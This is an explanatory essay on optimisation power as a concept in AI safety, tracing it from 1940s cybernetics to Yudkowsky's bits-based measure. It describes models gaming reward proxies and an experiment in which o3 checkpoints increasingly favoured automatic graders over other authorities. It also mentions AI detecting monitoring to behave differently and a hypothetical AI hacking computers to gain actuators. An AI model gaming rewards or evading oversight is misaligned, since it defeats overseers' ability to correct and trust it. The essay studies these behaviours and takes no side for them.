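# Optimisation power and the difference between dangerous AI and faulty machinery

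## The claim and the terms it needs

In writing on AI safety, optimisation power means how strongly a process steers events towards a target. An optimiser is anything that does this steering, such as a chess program that finds winning moves or a firm that finds ways to cut its costs. Since the 2000s, several writers have argued that this capacity could make an advanced AI dangerous, and that it matters much more than whether the machine is conscious, whether it bears anyone ill will or what its designers intended. On this view, a dangerous AI differs from a faulty machine, which does its job badly, because it does the wrong job well and may find ways round the people who try to stop it. Critics answer that nobody has said clearly which systems count as optimisers.

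### A reversed sign

In 1962 the rocket carrying NASA's Mariner 1 space probe veered off course, and engineers destroyed it about 290 seconds after launch because they feared where it might crash. The textbook chapter *Risk Amplifiers* traces the loss to a missing hyphen in a line of code, which led the software to send the wrong guidance signals. The error was expensive and could have killed people, but it did not steer the rocket toward any particular target. Errors in ordinary software usually have this kind of result, a crash or meaningless output.

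Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a slip of about the same size with a very different result. Their team at OpenAI was giving further training to GPT-2, an early language model, so that it would continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" way. Nobody can write down a formula for happy prose. The researchers therefore had people read four possible continuations and pick the best, and from those choices they trained a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation a score r. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to score highly. With nothing else in place this step wrecks the writing, because text can please a scoring network without being English, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from what the original model would have written. The quantity they maximised was

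R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the opening passage, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The number β sets how heavily the drift counts.

A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips explain the result if the first applied to R as a whole. Minus R rewards the model for departing from English, and the second flip turns that reward back into a penalty, leaving minus r with the usual penalty. Training now pushed GPT-2 towards the worst-rated text it could find while still keeping its prose fluent.

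The instructions told the human raters to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations very low. The raters did so, and each low rating must have defined the model's target more precisely. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem when the run was over. They called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested that a rater could have stopped the run with a device like the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

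But gibberish is a less reliable sign of malfunction than this contrast suggests. In another run, the researchers deliberately left out the penalty and trained GPT-2 to score highly on an automatic measure of positive sentiment. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Loosening the penalty raises the score even as the writing gets less natural, so someone who does not know what was being scored could easily mistake successful optimisation for a breakdown.

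### The argument in five steps

Most of the argument is in *Optimization*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, and in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Harm on a large scale requires steering events.
2. Steering requires finding means that work.
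3. The capacity to find such means needs neither feeling nor malice.
4. The capacity serves whatever objective the system has, whether or not anyone intended that objective.
5. So the capacity is what to look for in judging whether an AI could be dangerous.

Premise 2, that steering requires finding means, is close to a definition. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but people call both engines because each turns another form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that predicts and steers as intelligent. The chess program Stockfish qualifies within chess, since it steers nearly every game against a human to a win, whatever the human tries.

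Premise 3, on feeling and malice, mixes definition with fact. If intelligence is defined as a kind of work, the definition doesn't rule out a machine that does the work without feeling. Whether a machine could steer the wider world as well as Stockfish steers a chessboard, and do so without experience, is an empirical question, and nobody has decisive evidence on it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their "best guess" that it could in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page of the supplement. They compare such a machine to a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs. They add that the argument does not depend on the guess, and this seems right, because the capacity would still do the damage even if consciousness came with it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, describes the concern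 as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to deception. A system needs no inner life to detect when people are monitoring it and to behave differently when they are not.

Premise 4 can be true by construction. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a map Ω with three inputs: a number k for its power, a function g that assigns a value to each state of the world, and a starting distribution p over those states. At k = 0, the map returns p unchanged. As k grows, the map shifts probability towards states where g is high. The definition lets k and g vary independently, so an optimiser with any amount of power can have any target.

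Whether skill and aims vary independently in machines that people actually train is a further, empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they do, because reality corrects a system's predictions but not its aims. Two systems that become very good at forecasting the sky outside a window will converge on the same forecast, whereas two equally skilled generals may be fighting for opposite sides. More data and computing power may therefore correct a system's mistakes about the world without changing its aims. This is a good reason to expect that bad aims won't be corrected automatically, but it doesn't prove that training must produce them.

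The premise most open to attack is the empirical claim that large-scale harm requires steering, which is false as it stands. *Risk Amplifiers* lists leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, which did enormous damage although nobody was aiming at it. A defender can say that the manufacturers were steering towards products that sold, and that the damage was a side effect of doing so competently. The premise then holds for these cases, but only if a whole industry counts as the optimiser.

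Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, raises another objection. He asks what difference it makes whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI launch cheap printed drones that kill people. He argues that the danger comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that with enough drones even "an utterly random process" would be enough to cause harm. Lanier is right that an optimiser without an actuator harms nobody. But somebody has to supply a random process with drones, and it becomes harmless once somebody takes them away. The hypothetical AI in *Optimization* finds its own actuators by breaking into computers over the internet and having new technology built. The premise looks sound in a narrower form: harm that continues despite competent efforts to stop it usually requires steering.

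Yudkowsky called the notion of a powerful optimisation process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Optimisation power is necessary because an AI with very little ability to steer the future can do neither much good nor much harm. It is sufficient only for large effects of some kind, which could include a cure for cancer. The five steps establish danger only if we add that the AI's objective departs from what people want and that the AI has some way of acting on the world. Optimisation power is therefore necessary for an AI to do great harm through its own choice of actions, but sufficient only when combined with those two conditions.

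### Objectives and their stand-ins

Four terms recur throughout the debate, and the example of a driver following a satnav to catch a flight illustrates them all. The driver's objective is to reach the gate before it closes. A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from worse to better, and the driver's has a missed flight at the bottom, a sprint through the terminal somewhere above it and an hour to spare at the top. The satnav has no such ranking. It works from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the driver wants, which here is the estimated time of arrival. It will send the car down a narrow street past a primary school to save forty seconds, because the estimate does not include the peace of that street. A full tank is an instrumental subgoal, something worth having because it helps with many different ends, such as catching a flight or getting to a wedding.

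Russell's description generalises the school street example. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

The GPT-2 project had the problem with proxies even when its code was correct. In a second task, the team trained the model to summarise articles, again from human ratings. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the raters worked fast, and choosing a summary that copied whole sentences was a quick way to be sure it was accurate. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. The raters strongly preferred the copied summaries, although the researchers thought the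 human ones were better.

### Pressure on a system and optimisation by it

In all of these GPT-2 examples, the training process searched for high scores. GPT-2 itself only produced likely next words, and training changed which words those were. Optimisation pressure, in this sense, is selection applied to a system from outside, and it can produce a system that does no optimising of its own.

Training can leave a model with odd habits. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and the habit grew with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses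 but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to answers given without it. As with the reversed sign, a mistake about what to reward produced a consistent tendency. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models had mentioning goblins as a goal, or would have looked for another way to do it if someone had blocked the usual one.

Training can also produce a model that runs its own search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that must do well on varied inputs may do better by planning its answers than by memorising one for each input. The literature calls such a model a mesa-optimiser; "learned optimiser" is a plainer name. Its objective has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. The usual illustration is human evolution, which selected for leaving offspring but produced people who pursue pleasure and love and use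 contraception.

Distinguishing a leftover habit from the pursuit of a goal takes an experiment, such as the one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that automatic graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other set implied the reverse. A model with a fixed habit should write loops the same way in both conditions, while a model that pursues the grader's approval should switch. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, the tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning continued. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, the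 difference between the copies stayed small. This is evidence that optimisation pressure on a system can produce something like optimisation by the system. The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether the model runs an internal search.

### A fault and a wrong objective

A satnav that freezes has a fault, meaning that it departs from its intended function in a way that serves no objective. If the driver enters the wrong airport, the satnav works perfectly but has the wrong objective, and better traffic data would get the car to the wrong airport sooner.

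In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a learned system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. Suppose the system plans with one component that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but if the scoring is biased, they also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Ordinary engineering progress can therefore make the second problem worse.

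In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that learned to reach a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but ran to the old spot. They suggest that such failures might be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. This idea underlies the view, reported in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), that the products of optimisation deserve separate treatment from "mere accidents".

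The distinction is harder to draw outside a game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal often makes a system fail at its task as well, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that visibly fails. A single event can also involve both a fault and effective optimisation for a wrong goal. The reversed sign in OpenAI's code was a fault, since it served nobody's purpose, but it also gave the training process a wrong objective, which the process then optimised very well.

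The main criticism of the argument is that a thermostat, a bottle cap and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl also seem to bring about particular results. If they are optimisers too, looking for optimisation will not pick out the dangerous machines. A commenter on *Optimization* raised a version of this objection in 2008, arguing that any behaviour optimises something if there is no limit on the preferences we may attribute to a system. Yudkowsky replied that a guess about a system's preferences is worth making only if it yields predictions in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. But a guess about a thermostat's preferences also meets that test.

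## Purposeful machines without minds, 1943 to 1965

In 1917 the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was discussing whether a thermostat, or the governor that steadies a steam engine, acts with a purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines do, and that an observer can recognise the purpose by watching what the machine does. Their seven-page essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

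The essay grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. A gunner can't see what a pilot intends and must infer it from the aircraft's track. The essay likewise treats every purpose as something to infer from observed behaviour.

### A torpedo that listens

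The essay's main example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, which might steer by the sound of a ship's engines. Rosenblueth and his co-authors define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. This covers almost everything that happens, so they divide it into successively narrower classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, as a torpedo does with its own motor. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird controls energy that stays in the air around it.

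"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning an end condition that brings the object into a definite "correlation", whether spatial or temporal, with something else. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is contact with the target's hull. A roulette wheel is designed to have no such condition. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any final state. People use guns for definite purposes but can also fire them at random, so the paper does not treat the goal as belonging to the gun.

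The essay next divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. A torpedo that runs straight along the course its crew set receives nothing from the ship after launch. A snake striking at a frog is similar, because the strike is over before a nerve signal from the eye could correct it. The listening torpedo keeps receiving signals from its target and uses them to reduce its error. Engineers call this negative feedback, and the essay reserves the old philosophical word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that works this way.

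Whether such feedback succeeds depends on the size of each correction. Suppose the ship lies 10 degrees to the left of the torpedo's heading, and each correction turns the torpedo by g times the error. Each correction then multiplies the error by (1 − g). With g = 0.5, the error goes from 10 degrees to 5 to 2.5 and keeps shrinking towards zero. With g = 2.5, it goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 to −33.75, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalls asking Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot like this. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor who tries to drink from a glass of water swings the glass more widely as it nears the mouth, and spills the water.

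Overshooting a target is a fault in a machine's feedback. A torpedo that turned round and homed on the engines of the submarine that launched it could have perfect feedback but the wrong objective.

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the cat's a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage. The scheme therefore already separates a machine's goal from its ability to achieve it, since a torpedo that aimed ahead of the ship would have the same goal as one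 that chased the sound, but would be better at reaching it.

These definitions don't mention consciousness because the method considers only a thing's inputs and outputs, and leaves its internal structure to another kind of study. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" aims for a single analysis of machines and organisms, and says that no qualitative difference between the two had yet appeared that would require separate methods. It also defends the concept of purpose, which scientists had rejected largely because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The torpedo's behaviour needs no such cause, because the torpedo is steered by the sound of the engines, which reaches it before the collision.

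The essay defends the concept of purpose partly by basing it on our awareness of voluntary acts. Someone who lifts a glass of water, for example, chooses to drink, and the muscles follow without separate orders. But the essay gives no rule for applying the concept to a torpedo, and it concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". It keeps the concept on the grounds that it is useful.

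### Taylor's objection

*Cybernetics* brought the essay many more readers. One of the essay's critics, the philosopher Richard Taylor, argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that its definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object such as a lamp post behaves whenever something moves past it. The essay also defines a goal in terms of "correlation" but never defines that word. In ordinary use it means only that two things are mutually related, and almost any state in which a process happens to end would meet that condition.

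In Taylor's best example, the target ship hauls in a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. If a wave knocks the torpedo aside, the rope pulls it back, and if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, until it reaches the hull. To an observer who can't see the rope, it behaves much like the machine that follows the sound of engines, but hardly anyone would say it was trying to hit the ship.

Taylor also thought the definition left too much out. A knight may spend a lifetime looking for the Holy Grail, but if there is no Grail, his movements can't be correlated with it. Even the homing torpedo fits the definition badly, because its purpose is surely to destroy the ship rather than to touch it, and that purpose belongs to the navy that fired it. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on the purposes of people.

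Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object strongly to almost everything they had written. They asked the reader to imagine a car chasing a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were driving instead of a person. The man would be in much the same danger either way.

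Rosenblueth and Wiener could have excluded the torpedo on a rope under their 1943 scheme, which counted only active behaviour as purposeful. The torpedo's behaviour is passive because it supplies none of the energy for its own movement. But in their reply they dropped that restriction and accepted that passive things could behave purposefully too, giving a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. If a compass needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why the torpedo on the rope, or a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, should not have one as well.

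Taylor had the stronger argument about the definition, but his alternative was no better. In a rejoinder, he argued that a purposeful agent wants something and believes that a course of action will bring it about. He then allowed that the belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. If beliefs and desires can be that tacit, an observer has to infer them from behaviour, and must still decide which behaviour justifies the inference.

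The car example still shows that people can have good reason to care about purposeful behaviour, whatever is going on inside the machine. But neither side had a way to say how much purpose a thing has. The torpedo on the rope reaches the ship only while the rope holds, and the listening torpedo fails if the ship stops its engines. A human driver can cope with a blocked road, a flat tyre or a man who hides in a shop. Later definitions, based on convergence on a target from many starting points, make this difference a matter of degree.

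### Intelligence as selection

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested that what people call intellectual power may be the same thing as "power of appropriate selection", which could be counted. He pointed out that almost any problem in a book of puzzles comes down to picking one element from a given set. If a sealed box persistently picked the right answers to hard problems, he argued, we could hardly deny that it was showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.

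Suppose a school has 20 lessons to place, each in the morning or the afternoon, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible timetables avoids every clash. A head teacher who checked one a minute, day and night, would need about two years to check them all. A machine that checked a thousand a second would finish in under 18 minutes, but the head teacher would still have to tell it what to look for. If there are 16 possible rules, the head teacher selects one of the 16, and the machine uses it to select one timetable from more than a million.

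Ashby called this amplification and compared it with what machines do for muscle. A crane driver supplies a little power to the controls, and the engine supplies the power that lifts the load. Ashby thought the extra selection also needed a source, because a device can select better than chance only if it takes in information. The timetable machine gets this information by checking each candidate for clashes.

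Whether the result is useful then depends on what counts as "appropriate". If the head teacher picks a rule that omits the fact that nobody can teach in two rooms at once, the machine will search just as fast but produce an unusable timetable. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, also from 1956, Ashby imagined coupling a machine to a model of an economy and having it search for a state that met a few stated conditions, such as a ceiling on unemployment, a ceiling on violent crime and a floor under family income. The list has the weakness of every proxy, which is that the search does nothing to protect whatever the list leaves out.

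Counting options does not remove Taylor's difficulty either. A thermostat that sets the heating to on or off once a minute produces one of 2²⁰ possible sequences in 20 minutes. If only one sequence keeps the room at the right temperature, the thermostat has selected exactly as much as the machine that solved the timetable. Ashby's idea can be used to compare two systems that have the same options, but somebody has to decide what the options are.

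### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

By 1960 Wiener had a working example of a machine that could outdo its designer. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played draughts by looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces, and the program adjusted the weights with experience. Samuel reported in 1959 that, after eight or ten hours of play, such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

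In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, Wiener used the program to argue against the idea that people will always control machines because they build them. A machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before it finishes. In that case, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also imagined a machine that learned to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

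Samuel replied in *Science* a few months later with an article he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel could imagine a program that rewrote its own rules, or a machine that designed a more capable machine, but he insisted that someone would first have to tell it how.

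Wiener's argument could hold even if all of this is true. The war machine needs no will of its own to be dangerous. It plays for points because people told it to, and the danger comes from how well it plays. Samuel considers machines that carry out their instructions and machines that malfunction, but not machines that carry out the wrong instructions perfectly. When the reversed sign led GPT-2 to produce obscene text, nothing came out of the training run that OpenAI's researchers had not put in, yet the result was the opposite of what they wanted.

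Samuel's own program also shows that a person can "put in" a machine's instructions without knowing what they will lead to. He supplied the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but if he had been able to foresee the moves that would follow, he could have avoided losing to them. This matters because people would need to correct the consequences of the instructions in time.

Samuel has a good answer to anyone who expects a computer to become conscious and turn on its makers, and he is right that responsibility stays with the people who write the instructions. Wiener's warning is narrower than many later ones. His machine is dangerous because it acts faster than the people in charge of it can respond, so the argument would not apply to a slower machine, or to one whose actions they could undo. He did remark that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go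 together, but he did not explain why a machine with the wrong purpose would work to stop people from correcting it.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took up the idea of a machine that designs better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

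## Optimisation power measured in bits, 2008

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compares human-based measures such as IQ tests to a "Fly-Q" test for aircraft, standardised on the average pigeon, which would have been little help to the Wright brothers. He wanted a number that could apply to a person, a chess program or natural selection. Ashby had already counted the options a machine selects from. Yudkowsky's definition also ranks those options, so it also covers a system that finds a good option but not the best one.

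### Counting the better outcomes

The definition appears in *Optimization* and in a sequel that Yudkowsky published the following month, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An observer lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the system's preference ordering, counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divides by the total. The result is the chance of doing as well by picking an outcome at random. Its negative logarithm to base 2 is the optimisation power in bits:

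optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose eight flats are available and a tenant gets her second favourite. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one she got, a fraction of 1/4, so she scores 2 bits. Her favourite would have scored 3 bits and the worst flat 0, because any choice would have been at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. Because the scale is logarithmic, the scores for separate achievements add up. If the tenant gets her favourite flat and the best of four parking spaces, the combined result is one in 32, and she scores 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

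Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle, and almost any rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts would break it. The Corolla is therefore highly optimised, though not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. Audiences sometimes told Yudkowsky that this sounded like the creationist argument that a rabbit could not come together by chance. He replied that creationists are right about chance but forget natural selection, which keeps the chance mutations that work. A high score is a reason to look for a cause other than random choice, but that cause need not be a mind.

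*Measuring Optimization Power* connects the score with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. If a switch could be at either 0 or 1 and someone forces it to 1, the laws of thermodynamics require that person to release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as waste heat. Since nobody minds the heat, the world has become more orderly in the ways that matter to that person, even though its total disorder has not gone down.

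### A lock with 10,000 codes

The score depends heavily on how the outcomes are counted. Suppose a combination lock has 10,000 equally likely codes, one of which opens it, and the outcome is the code on the dial when a burglar stops turning. A burglar who stops at the right code has hit one outcome in 10,000 and scores about 13.3 bits. If 100 of the codes open the lock, the same burglar using the same method scores only about 6.6 bits, because the score measures how small a share of the codes open the lock, regardless of how the burglar found one.

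If the observer ignores the dial and lists only two outcomes, "open" and "shut", opening the lock is worth 1 bit, although neither the lock nor the burglar has changed. As with Ashby's count, somebody has to choose the list of outcomes first. The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this kind of difficulty in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where he asked what a "random try" is.

A lock whose dial has rusted at the correct code is a worse problem, because it also ends up at the best of 10,000 outcomes and scores 13.3 bits without any search.

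Yudkowsky partly answered this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which describes the score as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization". Anyone who knows about the rust will give the open lock a probability of 1, which scores 0 bits because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The same idea fixes the count with two outcomes. If a person who spins the dial at random opens the lock once in 10,000 attempts, then "open" has a probability of 1/10,000 however few outcomes are listed, and the score returns to 13.3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts this version, and later repairs build on it. But it requires knowing what would have happened without the optimiser, which is easy for a lock and very hard for an economy.

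Yudkowsky also concluded that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar misuse of statistics, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the result is with an optimiser than without one. Suppose that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then count against the presence of an optimiser, which would have done far better, even though such a result would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

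### Easy problems with high scores

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit. If the ground slopes towards the target from every side, a system only has to keep going downhill. A larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to hit if there is no slope or the slope is misleading.

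A commenter called Toby gave an extreme case in the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. A program has to print 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program that prints only zeros scores 9,999,999 bits. If the goal is instead that the digits make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file, far more strings qualify and the score is lower, even though writing a good song is much harder than writing a program that prints zeros.

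Yudkowsky replied that people should not confuse the difficulty of a problem with the optimisation power that goes into solving it. A problem feels easy when our minds find a short solution without noticeable effort. His example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the machine still had to steer every game to a win. He thought Deep Blue should be compared with Kasparov, and its programmers with natural selection.

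He illustrated the point with draughts, which a recently developed program could play perfectly from the opening position. If easy searches did not count, he remarked, it would now be clear that draughts needs no optimisation power, since the solution runs as predictably as water flows downhill. Some readers took this to be his own view and objected that a problem still needs optimisation after somebody has solved it. He explained that he considered the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that task, though perhaps not the most efficient.

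This position is consistent, but it gives up part of the measure's purpose. Yudkowsky offered it as a way to "quantify the power of a mind", and as Legg pointed out, a simple program with an enormous score is not a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the problem more precise by comparing two tasks. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. The second is to find true or false values for the variables in a long logical formula that make the whole formula true. If the numbers and the formula are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, the scores are equal. But a desk calculator solves the first task at once by subtraction, whereas nobody knew a method for the second that was fast on every such formula.

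A system's score on one problem is therefore a poor guide to what it would do on the next. This matters for AI safety because people want to judge a system before it can do damage. To do that, they need to know how hard its earlier successes were to find, as well as how improbable they were.

### Dividing by the resources used

Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, observed that exhaustive search is usually the best method if nobody counts the time or computing power. A burglar who tries every code in turn scores the same 13.3 bits as a locksmith who works out the code from the feel of the dial.

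Yudkowsky accepted that resources matter and proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. If each code takes five seconds to try, the burglar needs about seven hours on average, a rate of about 0.03 bits a minute. If the locksmith needs five minutes, the locksmith's rate is about 2.7 bits a minute. In Yudkowsky's account, optimisation power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is the ability to do so efficiently. Natural selection made butterflies, which no engineer can yet make, but Yudkowsky called it stupid by human standards because it used billions of years and the resources of a whole planet.

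Armstrong later defended the undivided score against Tyler's objection. He argued that exhaustive search scores well only if it has time to finish, so an AI that will be destroyed in a year scores nothing if its search takes two. In his view, the score makes sense if it is applied to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available. Tyler largely conceded the point.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He included "cross-domain" because a beaver builds dams very well but can build little else. He also thought that a measure of intelligence should count solutions that ignore the boundaries of a task as creative, such as winning at chess by lifting the opponent's queen off the board or by shooting the opponent. But nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a game that allows such solutions. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can measure optimisation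 power exactly on any real-world problem, and he treated it as an ideal that practical tests can only approximate.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that dividing optimisation power by resources made little sense. Consider a system that only guesses at random. The best of 1,024 guesses typically scores about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20. Its score per guess falls from about 0.01 bits to 0.00002, so by this measure the same system becomes less intelligent the longer it runs. Yudkowsky gave a similar example, in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per calculation, but the second mind gains 40 bits from twice the calculations, while doubling the number of random guesses adds only one bit. He agreed that the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed.

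Hanson suggested using a production function, a formula from economics that gives a system's output on a task in terms of its inputs. The function could show how much the output would rise if the system had, say, more memory. Yudkowsky answered that this requires a way to value the inputs. Market prices might show how much processing power is worth a given amount of memory, but a more powerful system might value them differently. He conceded that his own division was "handwaving" and said that he might have to settle for a ranking, in which one mind is above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs of minds could then not be ranked, because one does better with little computing power and the other with a lot.

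Counting bits per second would not fix the problem with the division. Richard Kennaway suggested this measure in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, but immediately noted that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

Hanson had also asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point about Donald Trump, who is powerful because he has the authority of the US government, not because his brain is the best optimiser on Earth. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits, which leaves open how much of a result to credit to the mind and how much to its resources. An anonymous commenter asked him to imagine two identical computers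 buried on the Moon, running the same software, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get itself out. Only that computer can have much effect on the future, and it is unclear whether the energy counts as part of the optimiser.

A measure of danger should include the energy available to an optimiser, since an optimiser that cannot act on the world harms nobody. But anyone predicting what an AI would do with more money has to separate that energy from the AI's skill.

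### When a goal shortens the description

All of these calculations require a preference ordering, which an observer usually has to infer. Hanson had objected in a comment that any behaviour is the best possible according to some preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks: if 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence?

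He answered that supposing a goal should make the description of events shorter. Sending somebody the results of 30 coin tosses takes 30 bits. Adding that a mind wanted that exact sequence makes the message longer, because it must still contain the sequence, as the mind's goal, along with the claim about the mind.

A shopkeeper might change the code of a lock every night and still find the lock open every morning. Listing the codes on the dial for 100 mornings takes about 1,329 bits. But if the recipient already knows each night's code, the sender only needs to say that somebody wants the lock open and can open it. That might take a few dozen bits, and it also lets the recipient predict that the lock will be open the next morning.

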